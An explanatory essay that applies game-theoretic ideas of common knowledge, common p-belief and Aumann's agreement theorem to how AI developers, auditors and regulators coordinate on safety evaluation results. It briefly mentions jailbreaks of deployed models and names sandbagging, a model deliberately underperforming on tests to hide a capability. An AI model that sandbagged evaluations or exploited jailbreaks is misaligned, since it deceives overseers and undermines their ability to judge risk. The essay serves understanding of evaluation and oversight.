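# Common knowledge of AI safety evaluation results among developers, auditors and regulators who start from different beliefs

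## What does it take for an evaluation result to be common knowledge?

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI system, or the precautions around it, to judge whether the system is too dangerous to use as planned. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge is relevant to these evaluations because several organisations often have to act on the same one, and what each should do depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

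Those organisations are a developer, which builds the model; an auditor, which here means any outside body that tests the model or checks the developer's own tests; and a regulator, which here means any public authority that can restrict the model's release. Real bodies do not always fit one of these roles exactly. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government but does an auditor's work, and companies have no obligation to follow its advice.

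Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations test what the system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour such as lying, or assess the company's safety procedures. The result is a score or a finding, and the developer may respond by adding safeguards, disclosing the problem or postponing the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision.

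The decision about how to respond to a result often formally belongs to the developer alone, but its effect depends on auditors and regulators too. Suppose a released model fails a test of hacking ability. The developer might be willing to withdraw it, but only if the regulator will hold rival models to the same test, since otherwise customers will move to a competitor, taking the danger with them. The regulator might prefer to leave the matter to the developer, but only if it is confident that the developer has seen the result and means to act. Each has to consider what the other knows and what the other takes it to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example with the same structure, from the economist Thomas Schelling. A couple lose each other in a department store, and neither can simply predict where the other will go, because the other is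 trying to predict the same thing about them.

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it could not tell which users were US citizens. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government had reportedly reacted to Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable search for cyber vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models already did. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreaks. On this account, neither side denied that the jailbreak existed, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

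### Four claims inside one result

Saying that the parties "know the result" could mean that they know any of four claims. The *report claim* is that the evaluator issued a report stating a certain result. The *score claim* is that the evaluator ran the test as described and got that result. The *validity claim* is that the test measures what it should. The *risk claim* is that the model is safe enough for the developer's planned use.

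People easily infer the risk claim from the report claim, but each step between them can fail. If a result is fabricated, the report claim is true but the score claim is false. If a model performs worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, the score is true but the test has missed the capability. A sound test of hacking skill doesn't settle the risk claim if the real danger lies in biology, or in safeguards that the test didn't cover.

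After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI and OpenAI publicly reported different results for its safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI reported that its experts had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that the final version had blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in its own tests. AISI could not properly test that final version.

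Anyone could see that both organisations had made these statements, so the report claim was secure. For OpenAI's tests of the final version, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the score claim was true. AISI's finding, even if entirely correct, described a configuration that OpenAI had since changed, which limits what it can show about the version on sale. In the article, an opinion piece, Shakeel Hashim argues that developers should not make the final call on releases. On the risk claim, he concludes only that GPT-5.5 might or might not be safe and that outsiders had no way to tell.

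Evaluators have doubts about the validity claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

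### What each party believes before the test

Even parties who agree about the test may start from different beliefs about the model. A party's *prior* is the probability it gives to a claim before it sees the evidence, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that the model is dangerous equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio above 1 should raise a party's estimate of the danger and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

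In an invented example, before any test, the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 2%, the auditor at 10% and the regulator at 40%. All three accept that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. They also agree that deployment is acceptable when the probability of danger is below 5%.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, for a pass and 0.70 / 0.05, or 14, for a fail. A fail is much stronger evidence of danger than a pass is of safety. On their priors alone, the developer would deploy the model, but the auditor and the regulator would not.

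The example assumes that the parties agree on the 95% and the 30%, but real parties often don't. Those figures describe how well the test separates dangerous models from safe ones, so agreeing on them means agreeing on most of the validity claim.

### From mutual knowledge to common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. The lateness is *mutual knowledge* because everyone knows it, though each student may think that she alone does. It becomes common knowledge when one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

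A fact is mutual knowledge of order 1 if everyone knows it, and of order 2 if everyone also knows *that* everyone knows it. In general, a fact is mutual knowledge of order *n* if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge of order *n* − 1. A fact is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge of every order.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), where he used it to explain how people come to follow conventions, including those of language. Because no finite mind can work through an infinite series of beliefs about other people's beliefs, he looked for a short list of conditions that would generate the series. On his account, common knowledge needs a basis, which is some state of affairs such as a statement made in front of the whole group. Everyone must have reason to believe that the basis holds, and the basis must give everyone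 reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too. The basis must also indicate the fact in question to everyone.

Lewis also required that the members of the group know they share inductive standards and background information, so that whatever one of them can infer from the basis, the others can too. Otherwise, a regulator might draw a conclusion from a press conference and have no reason to think that the developer had drawn the same one.

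Lewis's central notion was "having reason to believe", not knowledge, as Vromen (2023) points out in *Reasoning with reasons*. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", since his conditions don't ensure that what the group has reason to believe is true. Game theorists mostly used other definitions, which they developed independently, and Cubitt and Sugden (2003) argue in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* that some of the most valuable features of Lewis's theory were overlooked as a result. Parties with different beliefs have trouble meeting his requirement of shared standards, as discussed below.

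### Aumann's model

Economists use the definition from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which has the advantage that one can calculate with it. Neither Lewis nor Aumann was writing about AI. The following examples extend their definitions to evaluation results, which the literature on common knowledge does not do.

The formal model begins with a set of *states*, each a full description of the relevant facts. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "the AI model passed" is the set of all states in which the AI model passed. Each party has an *information partition*, which sorts the states into cells. The party can tell which cell contains the true state, but it cannot tell apart the states inside that cell. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses the example of a doctor who has narrowed her patient's illness down to five causes, two of which are infections. A positive lab test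 rules out the other three. The doctor then knows that the patient has an infection, because this is true in both remaining states, but she does not know which one.

In general, a party knows an event at a given state when every state that it cannot rule out belongs to the event. If Π*ᵢ*(ω) stands for party *i*'s cell at the state ω, the *knowledge operator* takes an event *A* and gives back the set of states at which the party knows it:

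K*ᵢ*(*A*) = { ω : Π*ᵢ*(ω) ⊆ *A* }

A party can only know what is true, because the actual state always lies in its own cell. Since K*ᵢ*(*A*) is itself an event, one can apply the operator again to find the states at which the regulator knows that the developer knows *A*. The states at which every party knows *A* form the event that *A* is mutual knowledge of order 1. The states at which every party knows that event give order 2, and higher orders are defined the same way.

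We can test for common knowledge without checking infinitely many orders of knowledge. To do this, we merge cells of the parties' partitions only as much as needed to get a single partition that never splits a cell of any party, called the *finest common coarsening*. An event is common knowledge at a state exactly when the cell of this merged partition that contains the state lies wholly inside the event.

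Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant on a diagram of the states, with one row for each party's partition. The ant can walk anywhere within a cell and can switch rows at any state. The states it can reach make up the cell containing its starting state in the finest common coarsening of the partitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves why this works by following the ant's path backwards. If the ant can reach a state where *A* is false, there is a chain in which, for example, the developer cannot rule out a state where the regulator cannot rule out that *A* is false. The stack of knowledge breaks at the level where that chain ends. If the ant can never leave *A*, the territory it covers is an event that every party knows whenever it occurs. Everyone therefore knows that everyone knows it, and the stack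 goes on forever. Economists call such an event *public* or *evident*.

### A private briefing, worked through

Suppose the auditor tests a model, sends the report to the developer, and may or may not brief the regulator in private. The developer does not find out whether the auditor did so. The report gives either a pass or a fail, and the regulator either has or has not been told, so there are four possible states. This setup copies an example of Liang's in which one agent is unsure whether the other is informed.

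| Party | States that it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Auditor | None: it can distinguish all four |
| Developer | pass-told and pass-untold; fail-told and fail-untold |
| Regulator | pass-untold and fail-untold |

Let the actual state be pass-told, and let *A* be the event that the report gives a pass, which consists of the states pass-told and pass-untold. The auditor and the developer know *A* at both states, but the regulator knows it only at pass-told. So at pass-told all three parties know that the report gives a pass, which makes the report claim mutual knowledge of order 1.

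Mutual knowledge of *A* stops at order 1. For order 2, the developer would have to know that all three parties know *A*, which is true only at pass-told, and the developer cannot tell pass-told from pass-untold. A cell of the developer's links pass-told to pass-untold, a cell of the regulator's links pass-untold to fail-untold, and another cell of the developer's links fail-untold to fail-told. Every state can therefore be reached from pass-told, so nothing about the report's content is common knowledge there, even though all three organisations know that the report gives a pass and the auditor knows which state is the true one.

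The auditor could try to repair this with a second private message, telling the developer in confidence that it has briefed the regulator. The developer then knows that the regulator knows, so the report claim reaches order 2. But the regulator doesn't know that the developer received this message, so order 3 fails. A further confidential message to the regulator would establish order 3 but not order 4.

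A game in Bonanno's textbook shows how the gap can lose people money. Abby picks 2, 4 or 6 at random. She gives one of two players, Bruno and Caroline, the number that is one less than her pick, and gives the other the number that is one more. The players sit in separate rooms, and each writes down a pair of numbers. If the pairs match and include Bruno's number, each player wins $1,000. Otherwise, each loses $1,000.

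They can agree on a plan beforehand, and the natural one is to write 1 and 3 when Bruno has a 1 or a 3, and 5 and 7 when he has a 5 or a 7. It fails, because when Caroline holds a 3 Bruno may have either a 1 or a 5, and she cannot tell which pair to write. A plan that groups 1 with 5 and 3 with 7 never fails. When Bruno has a 1 or a 5, Caroline can always work out that he does, he knows that she can, and so on up. Bonanno concludes that a successful plan has to rest on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. A standing agreement among a developer, an auditor and a regulator to "act together if the model fails" is a plan of this kind, and private briefings cannot support it. (Success here means guaranteed success. Parties who will settle for a good chance of it can make do with less.)

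### A letter to everyone, and a public release

Geurts (2024) opens an encyclopedia entry with an example that closely resembles the auditor's choice. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town by emailing them separately or by sending one message addressed to both. Both men learn that she is coming either way, but if she emails them separately, neither realises that the other knows.

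| Channel | Status of the report claim | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate private briefings | Mutual knowledge of order 1 | Nobody can tell who else has had a briefing |
| One letter that names all its recipients | Common knowledge, if receipt is beyond doubt | Any possibility that a recipient missed it |
| Public release | Common knowledge, and among outsiders too | Private versions, redactions, and details that nobody reads |

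Suppose that, in the worked example, a letter copied to all three parties is certain to arrive, and everyone knows this. Then pass-untold and fail-untold are no longer possible, and every party can distinguish the two remaining states, pass-told and fail-told. At pass-told, no party considers fail-told possible, so the report claim is common knowledge.

But suppose the letter might sit unopened in the regulator's inbox. The states in which the regulator hasn't been told are then possible again, the developer cannot tell whether the regulator has read the report, and the result is not common knowledge, just as with the briefing. This holds even if the chance is one in a million, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge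 in the strict sense. Later theorists have looked for substitutes. *Common p-belief* replaces "knows" at every level with "gives probability at least *p*", while *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops a notion that still supports the usual arguments in settings where events unfold over time and the traditional definition fails.

The strict definition is an idealisation, but a letter that lists its recipients comes much closer to it than a set of briefings does. Acknowledgements help, though each one may itself get lost. A meeting with all three parties in the room comes closer still, because everyone can see that everyone else is listening.

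A public release can have an effect even when every party already has the information. Bonanno's textbook includes a puzzle in which three students each wear a red or white hat and can see the others' hats but not their own. All three hats are red, so each student sees two red hats, knows that the hats are not all white, and knows that the others know this too. Still, however many times the professor asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats, they will always answer no.

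Then he announces that the hats are not all white, which they all already knew, and questions them again in the same order. The first student says no, which tells the others that she does not see two white hats. The second says no, which rules out every remaining case in which the third student's hat is white. The third student now knows that her hat is red. The announcement worked because the students had only two levels of knowledge before it, and the third student's deduction needs more.

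Publishing an evaluation result can therefore let the developer, the auditor and the regulator act when they had been waiting on one another, even if all three had already seen the result in private.

Nobody can be certain that everyone reads a public document. Lewis's account fits this situation better than the iterated definition does. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, treat it as an account of what makes an event public, and argue that a fact can be public in this sense even when common knowledge in the classical, iterated sense is impossible. A regulator that has not opened a report on the developer's website still has reason to believe that the report exists, and the developer has reason to believe that the regulator has such reason. This is plausible for the report's existence and headline result, but much less plausible for a qualification on page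 140.

Common knowledge also depends on which version of a report the developer releases. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and kept a fuller version private. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, read both and judged that the public report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Everyone can now know that two versions exist and that METR thinks they differ in an important way, but the contents of the private version are not common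 knowledge and cannot become so through attention to the public one.

### Where different priors come in

The knowledge operator is defined using cells and events, without probabilities. As Liang notes, what agents know depends only on their information partitions, while their posteriors also depend on the prior. Parties who start from different beliefs can therefore still have common knowledge of an evaluation result, as the running example can demonstrate.

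Each state now records whether the published report gives a pass or a fail and whether the model is dangerous or safe. After a public release, the developer, auditor and regulator can all tell a pass from a fail, but none of them can see directly whether the model is dangerous. All three therefore have the same two cells, one containing pass-dangerous and pass-safe and the other containing fail-dangerous and fail-safe. If the report gives a pass, the only states reachable through the parties' cells are pass-dangerous and pass-safe. The report gives a pass in both states, so it is common knowledge that the report gives a pass. Changing the regulator's prior from 40% to 4% or 90% doesn't affect this calculation, so different priors do not by themselves stop the report's result from being common knowledge.

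A party may doubt that a report is genuine, but this is a doubt about the channel. A signature or a phone call can reduce it, and the party's opinion about how dangerous the model is doesn't affect it. Priors of exactly zero would also need care, because theorists often leave out states with zero probability, but none of the three parties here is that certain.

The same calculation shows that the risk claim is not even mutual knowledge. The event that the model is safe contains pass-safe but not pass-dangerous, and no party can tell these two states apart, so nobody knows that the model is safe. The parties can only assign probabilities to the claim, and those depend on their priors. A pass has the same likelihood ratio for everyone, but the developer applies it to a prior of 2% and the regulator to one of 40%. Aumann's theorem that people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability doesn't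 apply here, because it assumes that they have the same priors.

An auditor that ran the test can know that the reported score is true, but a regulator reading the report cannot rule out a mistake or fabrication. How seriously the regulator takes that possibility depends on how much it already trusted the auditor. Even the auditor cannot be sure that the score is valid, because its records do not show whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or hid it. The auditor's view of which is more likely will depend largely on what it believed about such models before the test.

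Lewis's requirement of shared inductive standards leads to the same conclusion. Anybody would infer from "the report is on the auditor's website" that "the auditor issued a report", and would expect others to infer it too. Inferring that the score is true requires some trust in the auditor, and inferring that the test is valid requires a view about how models behave under testing. When Anthropic lifted the suspension of Fable 5, it called for a "shared industry framework" for evaluating the severity of jailbreaks, as the Center for AI Safety reported. In Lewis's terms, this was a request for common inductive standards. Such a framework might lead a developer and a government to weigh the next jailbreak in the same way, but it would not by itself close the gap between priors of 2% and 40%.

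## What is lost when the parties are only nearly sure of one another?

Real organisations are never completely certain that their messages arrive, so under the strict definition they can't make anything common knowledge by writing to one another. A small doubt about whether everyone heard a single announcement does the parties almost no harm, but the same doubt repeated along a chain of confirmations can stop them from acting together at all.

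### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein designed a game to show how badly a chain of confirmations can fail. The literature does not apply his game to AI evaluations, but it is easy to recast with a developer and a regulator.

Suppose the developer tests a model and is the only one to see the result. If the model fails, both parties should "suspend": the developer should withdraw it, and the regulator should order rivals to withdraw similar models. A developer that suspends alone loses its customers to rivals, and a regulator that does so faces a legal challenge it can't win without the developer's evidence. The table gives invented payoffs for a model that has failed.

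| | Regulator suspends | Regulator carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer suspends | 1 for each | −3 for the developer, 0 for the regulator |
| Developer carries on | 0 for the developer, −3 for the regulator | 0 for each |

If the model passed, a party that suspends gets −3 whatever the other does, and a party that carries on gets 0.

When the model fails, the developer's computer automatically emails the regulator's, which automatically confirms. The developer's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability *e*, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each party sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If *e* is 1%, an average of 99 messages get through before one is lost, so the parties will usually have many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Rubinstein showed that they will still never suspend if each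 reasons correctly about the other, even though it seems obvious that they should.

The argument starts with a developer whose model passed. The developer carries on, because suspending could only lose it 3. A regulator that has received no message knows that either the model passed, or it failed and the first message was lost. In the running example, the regulator's beliefs before the test imply a 31% chance of a fail, so with *e* at 1% it now gives less than half a percent to a fail and a lost message. The regulator is therefore almost certain that the developer is carrying on, so it carries on too.

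Now consider a developer whose model failed and whose first message has gone unanswered. One possibility is that the message went missing, which has probability *e*. The other is that it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. So the probability that the developer's own message went missing is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 / (2 − *e*)

This probability is more than one half, however small *e* is. If the message was lost, the regulator has heard nothing and so, by the previous step, carries on. Suspending would therefore give the developer a less than even chance of gaining 1 and a more than even chance of losing 3, so it carries on too.

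A regulator that received the first message, replied, and heard nothing more will conclude that its reply probably went missing. In that case the developer is still waiting for an answer to its first message and will carry on with the model, so the regulator carries on too. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose second message has gone unanswered, and to a party waiting for an answer to its fiftieth, so both parties carry on with a model that they both know has failed.

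The argument works only if the loss from acting alone is about as large as the gain from acting together, or larger. If a party that suspended alone lost only half a point, roughly even odds would be enough to justify suspending, and the argument would fail at the developer's first message.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof that confirmations can't guarantee joint action. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it must allow for the possibility that one fewer got through, which by assumption is not enough. Rubinstein's result is stronger and more surprising because his players don't insist on a guarantee. With the payoffs above, each would suspend if it thought the other at least 75% likely to join in, but neither ever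 becomes that confident.

Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the problem extends beyond two computers sending automatic replies. It also arises with more realistic timing, and among more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. An auditor that meets the developer one week and the regulator the next may therefore face it too.

### Why one message can do better than a hundred

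Suppose the developer's computer sends one email and the regulator's computer can't reply. The developer is 99% sure that the email arrived. A regulator that receives it knows that the model failed and that the developer knows this. The plan is for the developer to suspend after a fail and for the regulator to suspend on receiving the email. After a fail, the developer expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 from following the plan, compared with 0 from carrying on. A regulator that has received the email expects 1 from following it, so neither has a reason to depart from the plan.

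The parties do better without the confirmations because silence is evidence that something went wrong only when a reply was expected. Confirmations tell a sender that its earlier messages arrived, but there is always a last message, and its sender has reason to think it was more likely lost than not.

An auditor can use this by informing both parties itself. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game who gives both players the same information. The players can then coordinate on the risky joint action if the probability that a message fails is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. In the example here, suppose the auditor emails a failing result to the developer and the regulator separately, and each email goes missing with probability *e*. A party that gets the email expects a payoff of (1 − *e*) − 3*e* from suspending,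 which is positive when *e* is below 25%.

Separate private briefings do not produce common knowledge, but they can be enough for joint action. For that, each party must be confident that the auditor always tries to brief both of them, so the auditor should announce this practice publicly.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced the notion that separates the cases where near-certainty works from those where it doesn't. A party *p-believes* an event if it gives the event a probability of at least *p*, given what it knows. In the notation used for the knowledge operator, the states at which party *i* p-believes *A* are

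B*ᵢ*ᵖ(*A*) = { ω : P*ᵢ*(*A* | Π*ᵢ*(ω)) ≥ *p* }

An event is *p-evident* if every party p-believes it whenever it occurs. An event *A* is *common p-belief* at a state if some p-evident event *E* contains that state and every party p-believes *A* throughout *E*. Equivalently, everyone p-believes *A*, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes *A*, and so on without end. The definition works for parties with different priors, and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) states it in that form. However, the related theorem limiting how far the parties' probabilities can differ assumes a common prior.

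In the earlier example, an auditor sends a report to the developer and may or may not brief the regulator, so nothing about the report's content is common knowledge. Now let the developer be 99% sure that the regulator was briefed. When the state is fail-told, the auditor and the regulator know it, and the developer gives it 99% probability. That single state is therefore a 0.99-evident event, and the failing result is common 0.99-belief. If the developer gave the briefing only a 50% chance, the result would be common 0.5-belief. Common p-belief thus captures a difference that is lost under the strict definition, by which the result is not common knowledge in either case.

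A high enough *p* makes joint action reasonable. Let *E* be a p-evident event that can occur only if the model failed, and suppose each party plans to suspend whenever it p-believes *E*. If *E* occurs, both parties p-believe it and both suspend. So a party that gives *E* a probability of at least *p* must also give at least *p* to the model having failed and the other party suspending. It expects at least *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3, which is positive when *p* is above 3/4. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, give the general threshold. If *a* is the payoff from acting together, *b* from acting alone and *c* from playing safe, it is

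*p*\* = (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If the loss from suspending alone were 99, the threshold would be 0.99 instead of 0.75. Even above the threshold, common p-belief makes joint action a stable plan but does not guarantee it. If each party expects the other to carry on regardless, both will, even under full common knowledge.

The chain of emails never produces a *p*-evident event that could support suspension. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) analyses an example with the same structure. Any event that occurs only when the model has failed contains a state in which the fewest messages were sent. In that state, one party thinks it more likely than not that the exchange stopped one message earlier. That earlier state lies outside the event, so this party gives the event a probability below one half. No such event is therefore *p*-evident for any *p* of one half or more,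 and the model's failure is never common *p*-belief at those levels. The example also shows that extra information can do harm. If failure was very likely to begin with and the parties received no messages, the failure would be common *p*-belief for a high *p*, and the emails would prevent this.

Asking the parties about each other one at a time may not reveal the problem. Morris distinguishes common p-belief from *iterated p-belief*, in which one party p-believes the event, p-believes that the other p-believes it, p-believes that the other p-believes that the first does, and so on. The two notions coincide when *p* is 1 but differ when it is lower, because someone who is 60% sure of each of two things may be much less than 60% sure of both. In an example with six equally likely states and *p* at 0.6, Morris finds a state where the answer to every question of the form "does she think that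 he thinks…?" is yes, at any depth, but common 0.6-belief fails at the third level. He also proves that for any *p* below 1, an event can almost always be iterated p-belief without ever being common belief, even at a level just above one half.

A single public event avoids all this because it establishes every level at once. If the developer and the regulator are both at a hearing where the auditor reads out the result, and each is 99% sure that the other is listening, then "we both heard it" is 0.99-evident, and the result is common 0.99-belief. In a chain of confirmations, each new level depends on a new message, and the most recent message is always in doubt.

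### A public statement that one party doubts

So far the doubts have been about whether messages arrive. Different priors matter when everyone has received the message but may not believe it.

Suppose the auditor publishes a signed statement that the model passed the test. The developer thought a pass 90% likely beforehand, and thinks that the auditor would misreport a fail as a pass 5% of the time. The regulator thought a pass 50% likely and fears that the auditor would misreport a fail half the time, perhaps because the developer pays the auditor's fees. Both assume that the auditor would always report a real pass correctly. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities that the model really passed are

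Developer: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%

Regulator: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 67%

The report claim is common knowledge, since anybody can see the statement. The score claim is only common 0.67-belief. The public event is *p*-evident for every *p*, but the level of common belief in the score can't exceed the belief of the most doubtful party.

The two sources of doubt reinforce each other. If the regulator kept its 50% prior but shared the developer's trust in the auditor, it would reach 95%. It would also reach 95% if it kept its distrust but had thought a pass 90% likely. (The regulator of the running example, which gives danger a prior of 40%, expects a pass 69% of the time. With a one-half fear of misreporting, it would reach 82%.)

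Now suppose the model is already suspended and the parties are considering whether to lift the suspension together. Each gains 1 if both lift it and the pass was real, and a party that lifts it loses 3 otherwise. The confidence needed to lift it is again 75%. The regulator is only 67% confident that the pass was real, so it keeps the suspension in place. The developer is almost certain that the model passed, but if it knows the regulator's view, it knows that it would lose 3 by lifting the suspension alone, so it keeps the suspension too.

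Repeating the statement or collecting signed receipts for it would leave the regulator's confidence at 67%, because the regulator never doubted that the auditor had made the statement. For its confidence to exceed 75%, the regulator would have to put the chance of misreporting below one third, for example after seeing technical proof that the score is real, or raise its estimate of how likely the model was to pass in the first place.

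The calculation also assumes that the parties know about each other's doubts. A developer that mistakenly thought the regulator was as trusting as itself would expect the regulator to act too, and would lift the suspension alone.

### How people behave in experiments

Rubinstein's players are so careful that they never act. People in experiments are less careful, but they still treat a public announcement differently from a private message.

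*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) used a story about a butcher and a baker. Each can work alone for a guaranteed profit, or they can make hot dogs together, which may pay more but only if both choose to do it. Some participants learned the day's hot-dog price from a messenger, who also gave them varying amounts of information about what the other merchant had heard. Others learned it from a loudspeaker that everyone could hear. There were four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. About 10% of participants tried to work together when they had only private knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. More tried when they had common knowledge.

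A 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues had 247 participants. According to FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a database of replications, 39% chose to work together at the first level of knowledge, 43% at the second, 55% at the third and 70% under common knowledge. The other 30% in the common knowledge condition played safe even though the information came over a loudspeaker. The order of the conditions looks more reliable than the percentages, because the replicators excluded 345 other participants, more than they kept, and the 39% at the first level is far above the 10% in the original study.

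Krafft and colleagues used the 2014 data to test several mathematical models of people's choices. People might, for example, reason a fixed number of steps about what the other person will do. Or they might respond to the level of common p-belief they perceive, either by acting once it passes the threshold or by becoming steadily more likely to act as it rises. A model based on common p-belief explained the choices better than three alternatives did. This suggests that common p-belief helps describe what people do as well as what they ought to do, although the evidence comes from one simple task.

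The butcher-and-baker experiments told participants fairly explicitly who knew what. Organisations usually have to work this out for themselves, and people seem to be bad at it. Bolander and colleagues ran three experiments with 802 participants, using a two-person game in which the best outcome required a fact to be common knowledge. The rules allowed only a finite number of levels of shared knowledge, so the fact could never be common knowledge. Even when that number was low, players mostly acted as if they had common knowledge and claimed to be about as certain as if they did. They kept doing so despite heavy penalties when the other player chose differently. In follow-up questions and interviews, players said that coordination was guaranteed when it wasn't.

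De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied what people infer about others' knowledge, without asking them to act on it. In the second of two studies, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. The guards see it either openly in each other's presence or from separate aisles, and in two intermediate versions they spy on each other. Participants judged whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had watched openly, 89.5% said yes, compared with 17.5% when neither could see the other. In the first study, which gave 60 participants written stories, the figures were 63.3% for a public event and 23.3% when only one character knew about the other's knowledge.

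Most people correctly treat a public event as a basis for unlimited levels of knowledge, and a minority see those levels where they don't exist. For a developer and a regulator, seeing levels that don't exist is the more dangerous error. After a few cordial emails, each may feel sure that the other will act, and one of them may then suspend alone. The participants in all these experiments were individuals dealing with simple games and stories, and an agency with lawyers might be slower to assume that it had an understanding. But experts can make this kind of error too. De Freitas and colleagues report in a footnote that, while designing the second study, two of them credited a character with one more level of knowledge than the story supported, until the third of them noticed.

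## If a result is common knowledge, must the parties agree about the risk?

Suppose the auditor reads out a test result at a hearing, and nobody doubts that everyone else heard it. The developer, the auditor and the regulator may still disagree about how dangerous the model is. But they cannot disagree while their estimates are also common knowledge if they have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. If their priors differ, they can go on disagreeing even after disclosing everything.

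The theorems behind these claims come from economics, and the examples with developers and regulators are again adaptations.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. For this theorem to apply, the parties must have common knowledge of the probability each now assigns to danger, not just of the test result.

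*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) gives the proof for any number of people. For a developer and a regulator, let *H* be the event that the model is dangerous, let P be their common prior, and let *d* and *r* be the developer's and the regulator's posteriors for *H*.

1. Merge the two parties' partitions into their finest common coarsening, and let *M* be the merged cell that contains the true state. Because the posteriors are common knowledge, the developer's posterior is *d* and the regulator's is *r* at every state in *M*.
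2. The merged partition never splits a party's cell, so *M* consists of whole cells of the developer's partition, with no overlaps.
3. In each of those cells *C*, the developer's posterior is *d*, so P(*H* ∩ *C*) = *d* × P(*C*).
4. Adding up over the cells gives P(*H* ∩ *M*) = *d* × P(*M*), so *d* = P(*H* | *M*).
5. *M* also consists of whole cells of the regulator's partition. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with those cells gives *r* = P(*H* | *M*), so *d* = *r*.

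Step 5 depends on the common prior because it uses the same P for the regulator that steps 3 and 4 used for the developer. If the regulator had a different prior Q, step 5 would give *r* = Q(*H* | *M*), which need not equal *d*.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the developer's estimate of the risk is 10%. Then the developer would have reached 10% from any private findings consistent with the public facts. An outsider who had the developer's prior and knew only the public facts would therefore also estimate 10%. Likewise, if the regulator's estimate is common knowledge, it must match the estimate of an outsider with the regulator's prior. If the developer and the regulator have the same prior, both of their estimates must match the same outsider's, so they must be equal.

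The theorem's conclusion can fail if each party knows the other's posterior but the posteriors are not common knowledge. An example of Aumann's, recast for a developer and an auditor, has four equally likely states. The model is dangerous in states 1 and 4 and safe in states 2 and 3. The developer can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The auditor can tell only whether the state is 4.

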